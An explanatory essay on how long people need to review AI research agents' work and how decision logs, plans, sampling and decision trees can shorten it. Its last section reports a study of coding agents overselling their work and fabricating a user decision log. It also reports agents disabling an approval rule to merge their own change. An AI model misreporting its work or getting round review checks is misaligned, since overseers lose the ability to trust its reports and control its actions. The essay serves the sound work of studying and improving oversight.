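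Suppose a run contains *n* choices. A reviewer reads each one in *r* minutes, flags *f* of them as doubtful, and spends another *j* minutes judging each of those:

reviewing time = *n* × *r* + *f* × *j*

If *k* of the choices are consequential and her catch rate is *d*, she misses *k* × (1 − *d*) of them on average.

Suppose a run contains 200 choices and a reviewer reads each in one minute. She flags 15 and spends 10 minutes judging each of them. Reading takes 200 minutes and judging takes 150, so the review takes just under six hours. If five of the choices are consequential and she catches half of them on average, she misses an average of 2.5.

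Doing the study herself would have taken her 40 hours, or 2,400 minutes, so the review takes about a seventh as long. But even at a generous catch rate of one half, it leaves two or three of the five consequential choices unconsidered. At the 22% that teams without AI managed in the seven-hour replication events, she would miss 3.9 of the five.

If the agent instead lists 15 choices and she judges only those, the check takes 150 minutes. Assuming she judges them all correctly, she misses only the consequential choices that the list omits. If the list includes four of the five, she misses one, which is better than she would do by reading everything and takes less than half the time. If it includes only one, she misses four. The list is as good as a full reading if it includes half of the consequential choices, because she would have caught half by herself.

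The terms in the formula affect each other. If she reads each choice in half a minute, she saves 100 minutes but will probably catch fewer of the choices that matter. If she flags more choices, she may catch more of those but has to judge every choice she flags. In the original example, about 125 of the 150 minutes of judging already go to choices that turn out not to matter.

Ten minutes is a fair guess for a choice she can settle by rescoring saved answers, but far too little for one that requires new training runs. The formula also leaves out the time she needs to learn how the project works.

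### Measured review times

Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and collected their estimates of how long their agents usually ran and how long the researchers then took to make sense of the results.

| Typical length of a run | Researchers | Time to make sense of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 30 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| Up to 4 hours | 5 | 30 minutes to 3 hours |
| Up to 8 hours | 4 | 30 minutes to 2 hours or more |
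| Up to 19 hours or more | 2 | 2 hours or more |

The researcher with the shortest runs took longer to understand them than the agent took to complete them. With longer runs, the review usually took less time than the run. But this comparison doesn't show whether checking takes less effort than doing the work, because an agent may do in an hour what would take a person a week, or may spend the hour waiting for a program to finish.

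Nine of the 12 gave an upper limit, and none put it above three hours. The invented review takes nearly six hours. Real runs may contain fewer choices worth reading, but more likely people don't read them all. Suh and colleagues also surveyed 14 researchers who took part in a later experiment. Thirteen said they skimmed an agent's output and prioritised what looked important, and only two read a run's output from beginning to end. Seven said their agents produced too much to review completely.

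These are people's own estimates, which can be unreliable. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

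Those tools were far weaker than today's agents, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. But the study also measured checking time directly, from screen recordings. Across 44 tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or about 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Three quarters said they read every line the AI wrote.

For delegated research, 9% is probably too low. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they already had most of the context a reviewer needs. They also did much of each task themselves, so checking was a small share of their time. Once an agent does everything else, checking takes up nearly all the time a person spends on the task, even if the checking takes no longer than before.

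### Review queues

A reviewer who can't keep up has to let work wait or read it less carefully. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes both problems. Code output per engineer had tripled in a year, review had become a bottleneck, and customers reported that many changes were only skimmed. Before the company introduced an AI reviewer, 16% of its changes received substantive review comments. Afterward, 54% did, though a person still had to approve each change.

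According to Anthropic, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer needed an hour a day to read her share of her colleagues' code in 2024, reading the same share would now take eight hours. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read the extra lines.

People at Anthropic seem to have handed much of this reading to Claude. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude does the review, though a human still approves changes. In Fortune's video interview *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026), Boris Cherny, who heads the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, says that several Claude agents with different perspectives review code together and that this catches "pretty much every bug".

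Anthropic's analysis of past incidents on its claude.ai website gives a lower figure. It found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. Those bugs had already got past skilled engineers, so they were probably harder to find than most, and the review system may have improved since. But even a system that catches every bug may not catch a bad choice. A human approval also doesn't show how much of the change the person read.

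Other companies have similar queues. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a software vendor. The median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. The duration probably includes time a change spends waiting for a reader, so it reflects the queue more than how carefully people read. Osmani also reports that more than one in five reviews on GitHub now involves an agent.

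The formula doesn't include the work that can be wasted when studies queue for review. While one study waits, the agent can start three more that build on it. If the reviewer then rejects a choice in the first study, she may have to discard the others too, which gives her a reason to let a doubtful choice pass.

### Ways to lower the cost

Research groups can shorten reviews by giving people fewer choices to read or by making each choice quicker to judge. The common methods all leave some choices unchecked.

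#### Questions at the decision point

An agent can stop when it reaches a choice and ask the researcher what she wants. If she answers before any experiment depends on the choice, she can change it without rerunning anything. One participant in a study by Suh and colleagues wanted such checkpoints just before important decisions.

The agent can only ask about choices it recognises as choices. In a long run, a question may also come up at midnight, when the agent must either wait until morning or guess, and a guess gives the researcher one more choice to review. If the agent asked about all 200 choices in the invented run, she would spend as long on them as before and be interrupted 200 times.

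People may also read such questions less carefully as they come to trust the agent. In an interview with Willison, Cat Wu of the Claude Code team said that when the tool first came out, she read every permission request extremely carefully and often refused. As the models have improved, she has delegated much more of the work. Delegating more may well be reasonable for routine coding, but in research, approving by habit would defeat the purpose of asking.

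#### Decision logs

With a decision log, the agent keeps working and records each choice, the alternatives it considered and its reason. The researcher can then read all the entries together. Some of the people Suh and colleagues interviewed had built their own versions. One had their agent turn the session history into a diagram with clickable decision points, and another linked every task to the specification it came from.

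Such records can affect how much people delegate. All 12 interviewees said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One had become less willing to delegate long tasks after decisions he couldn't see caused him serious trouble.

A log lets a reviewer read only its entries instead of every choice in the code. But it omits any choice the agent didn't record, and a reviewer who has only the log can't tell whether an entry matches the code.

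#### Plans fixed in advance

A researcher can also settle choices before the run starts. If she spends an hour deciding 30 of them and uses the same plan for ten runs, the planning takes six minutes per run. A program or an AI reviewer can then check the code for departures from the plan. One interviewee kept a file of research objectives and analytical preferences and told the agent to consult it at every review.

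The plan can't cover choices she doesn't foresee, and an agent can follow it and still write faulty code, as one interviewee discovered. A plan can also commit her to a bad choice. If she specifies overall accuracy as the metric before she knows that deceptive transcripts are rare, an agent that follows the plan will rate the detector that never flags anything as the better one. She can reduce this risk by letting the agent propose changes to the plan, as long as it reports each change and also gives the result under the original rule.

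#### Reading only a sample

Most people read only part of what an agent produces, and the invented example illustrates how much they can miss. In two hours, the reviewer could read 68 randomly chosen choices, about a third of the total, and judge the five or so she flags. On average, she would miss more than four of the five consequential choices, and about 40% of the time she would catch none of them.

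A random sample is better for finding an agent's habits. If the agent handles missing data badly in a tenth of its choices, a sample of 68 choices will contain about seven examples, and she will probably notice some. She can then search the rest of the code for the same fault. But the sample will most likely miss a single unusual choice that reverses the conclusion.

She could instead read the parts she expects to matter most, such as the scoring code and the rules for excluding data. That should catch more than a random sample of the same size if she is right about where the consequential choices are. Combining the two would give her some chance of finding out if she is wrong.

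### Whether a decision tree makes review easier

Suh and colleagues designed Atlas to make an agent's decisions easier to find. It displays a run as a tree with the research goal at the root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and a reviewer can open any step to see what the agent did, why, and what it produced.

Fourteen researchers tested Atlas, each submitting two research goals. An agent worked on each goal for an average of 84 minutes and produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings. Each researcher then had 20 minutes to review one run in Atlas and 20 minutes to review the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer. Each review also came with half an hour of tutorials and surveys. Reading all 170 items in 20 minutes would have left about seven seconds for each.

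Participants rated Atlas higher than the standard workspace for helping them understand what the agent had decided and why, with a median of 6.0 against 3.8. All 14 preferred it for this purpose. Thirteen reported a lower workload, and the median workload fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a scale from 0 to 20.

The experiment measured only what participants reported. They may have understood the runs better, or a clear diagram may have made them feel that they did. Suh and colleagues didn't plant a bad choice and count how many participants found it, and they state that their results don't establish any improvement in the accuracy of checking. Both reviews had the same time limit, so the experiment also can't show that Atlas saves time.

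Some evidence suggests the benefit was real. The transcript in the standard workspace also described the directions the agent had postponed or ruled out, but participants often couldn't find them there. Six participants later used Atlas in their own research for about a week. One had concluded from a chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended data set.

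The tree probably helps more with research directions than with choices in code, because each step covers a whole turn of the agent's work and a run had only about 16 steps. In the scenario with Paul, he finds the experiment through the tree but learns about exact match only by opening the code. Two participants who looked for the reasoning behind a decision found a record of the steps but not the criteria the agent had used.

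### Whether an agent's own list can be trusted

Decision logs, decision trees and lists of 15 choices save time only if the agent's account of its work is accurate and reasonably complete. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, provides evidence on accuracy from about 8,600 real coding sessions. Most came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own work.

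In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an AI judge, Claude Opus 5, read each session and looked for overselling, meaning messages from an agent that would lead a reasonable user to think the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the evidence in the session supported. For example, an agent might report that all tests pass when it hasn't run them. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. It rated 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively, as severe.

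The two sets differ so much that it's hard to predict a rate for any particular research group. They involved different developers, tasks and models. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that he probably sees more of these problems than most users because he gives agents difficult, hard-to-check tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. Delegated experiments often fit that description, so a research group shouldn't assume its rate will be near the lower figure.

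Each rate is the share of sessions that contained at least one misleading claim. A long session counted even if its only misleading claim concerned a side issue or the agent corrected it later. A rate of 34.7% therefore doesn't mean that five of the 15 entries on an agent's list are false.

For a list of choices, omissions matter more than false claims, but the study covers omissions less. An agent that scores answers by exact match and never mentions it has left out a choice without overstating anything. The researchers found such omissions harder to detect than false claims, because the judge had to check the entire session to confirm that something was missing. A person checking that a list is complete has the same problem, and a full check would take up the time the list was supposed to save.

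In one severe case, an agent invented almost all of a decision log. It was supposed to interview a user about a software project and record the answers in a file that other agents would treat as settled. Its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up a specific decision for each one and saved them all as the user's own. The file would have looked clear and complete to a colleague, and the user objected only because they couldn't remember being asked anything.

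Agents can also interfere with the checks. The judge found that agents weakened or skipped a review process without permission in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.7% of Transluce's. In one session, an agent turned off a rule that required someone else's approval, merged its own change, and turned the rule back on. A research group can make this harder by running its checks from an account the agent can't control.

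A researcher can estimate how complete her agent's lists are without checking every run in full. For a few runs, she reads the code and writes down the consequential choices she finds before looking at the agent's list. If she finds 20 and 14 of them appear on the agent's lists, the lists include roughly 70% of such choices. In the invented example, a list that complete would let her spend 150 minutes and be left with 1.5 misses, compared with 350 minutes and 2.5 misses if she read everything. The true share is probably lower than 70%, because the agent may also leave out choices that are hard for her to notice.
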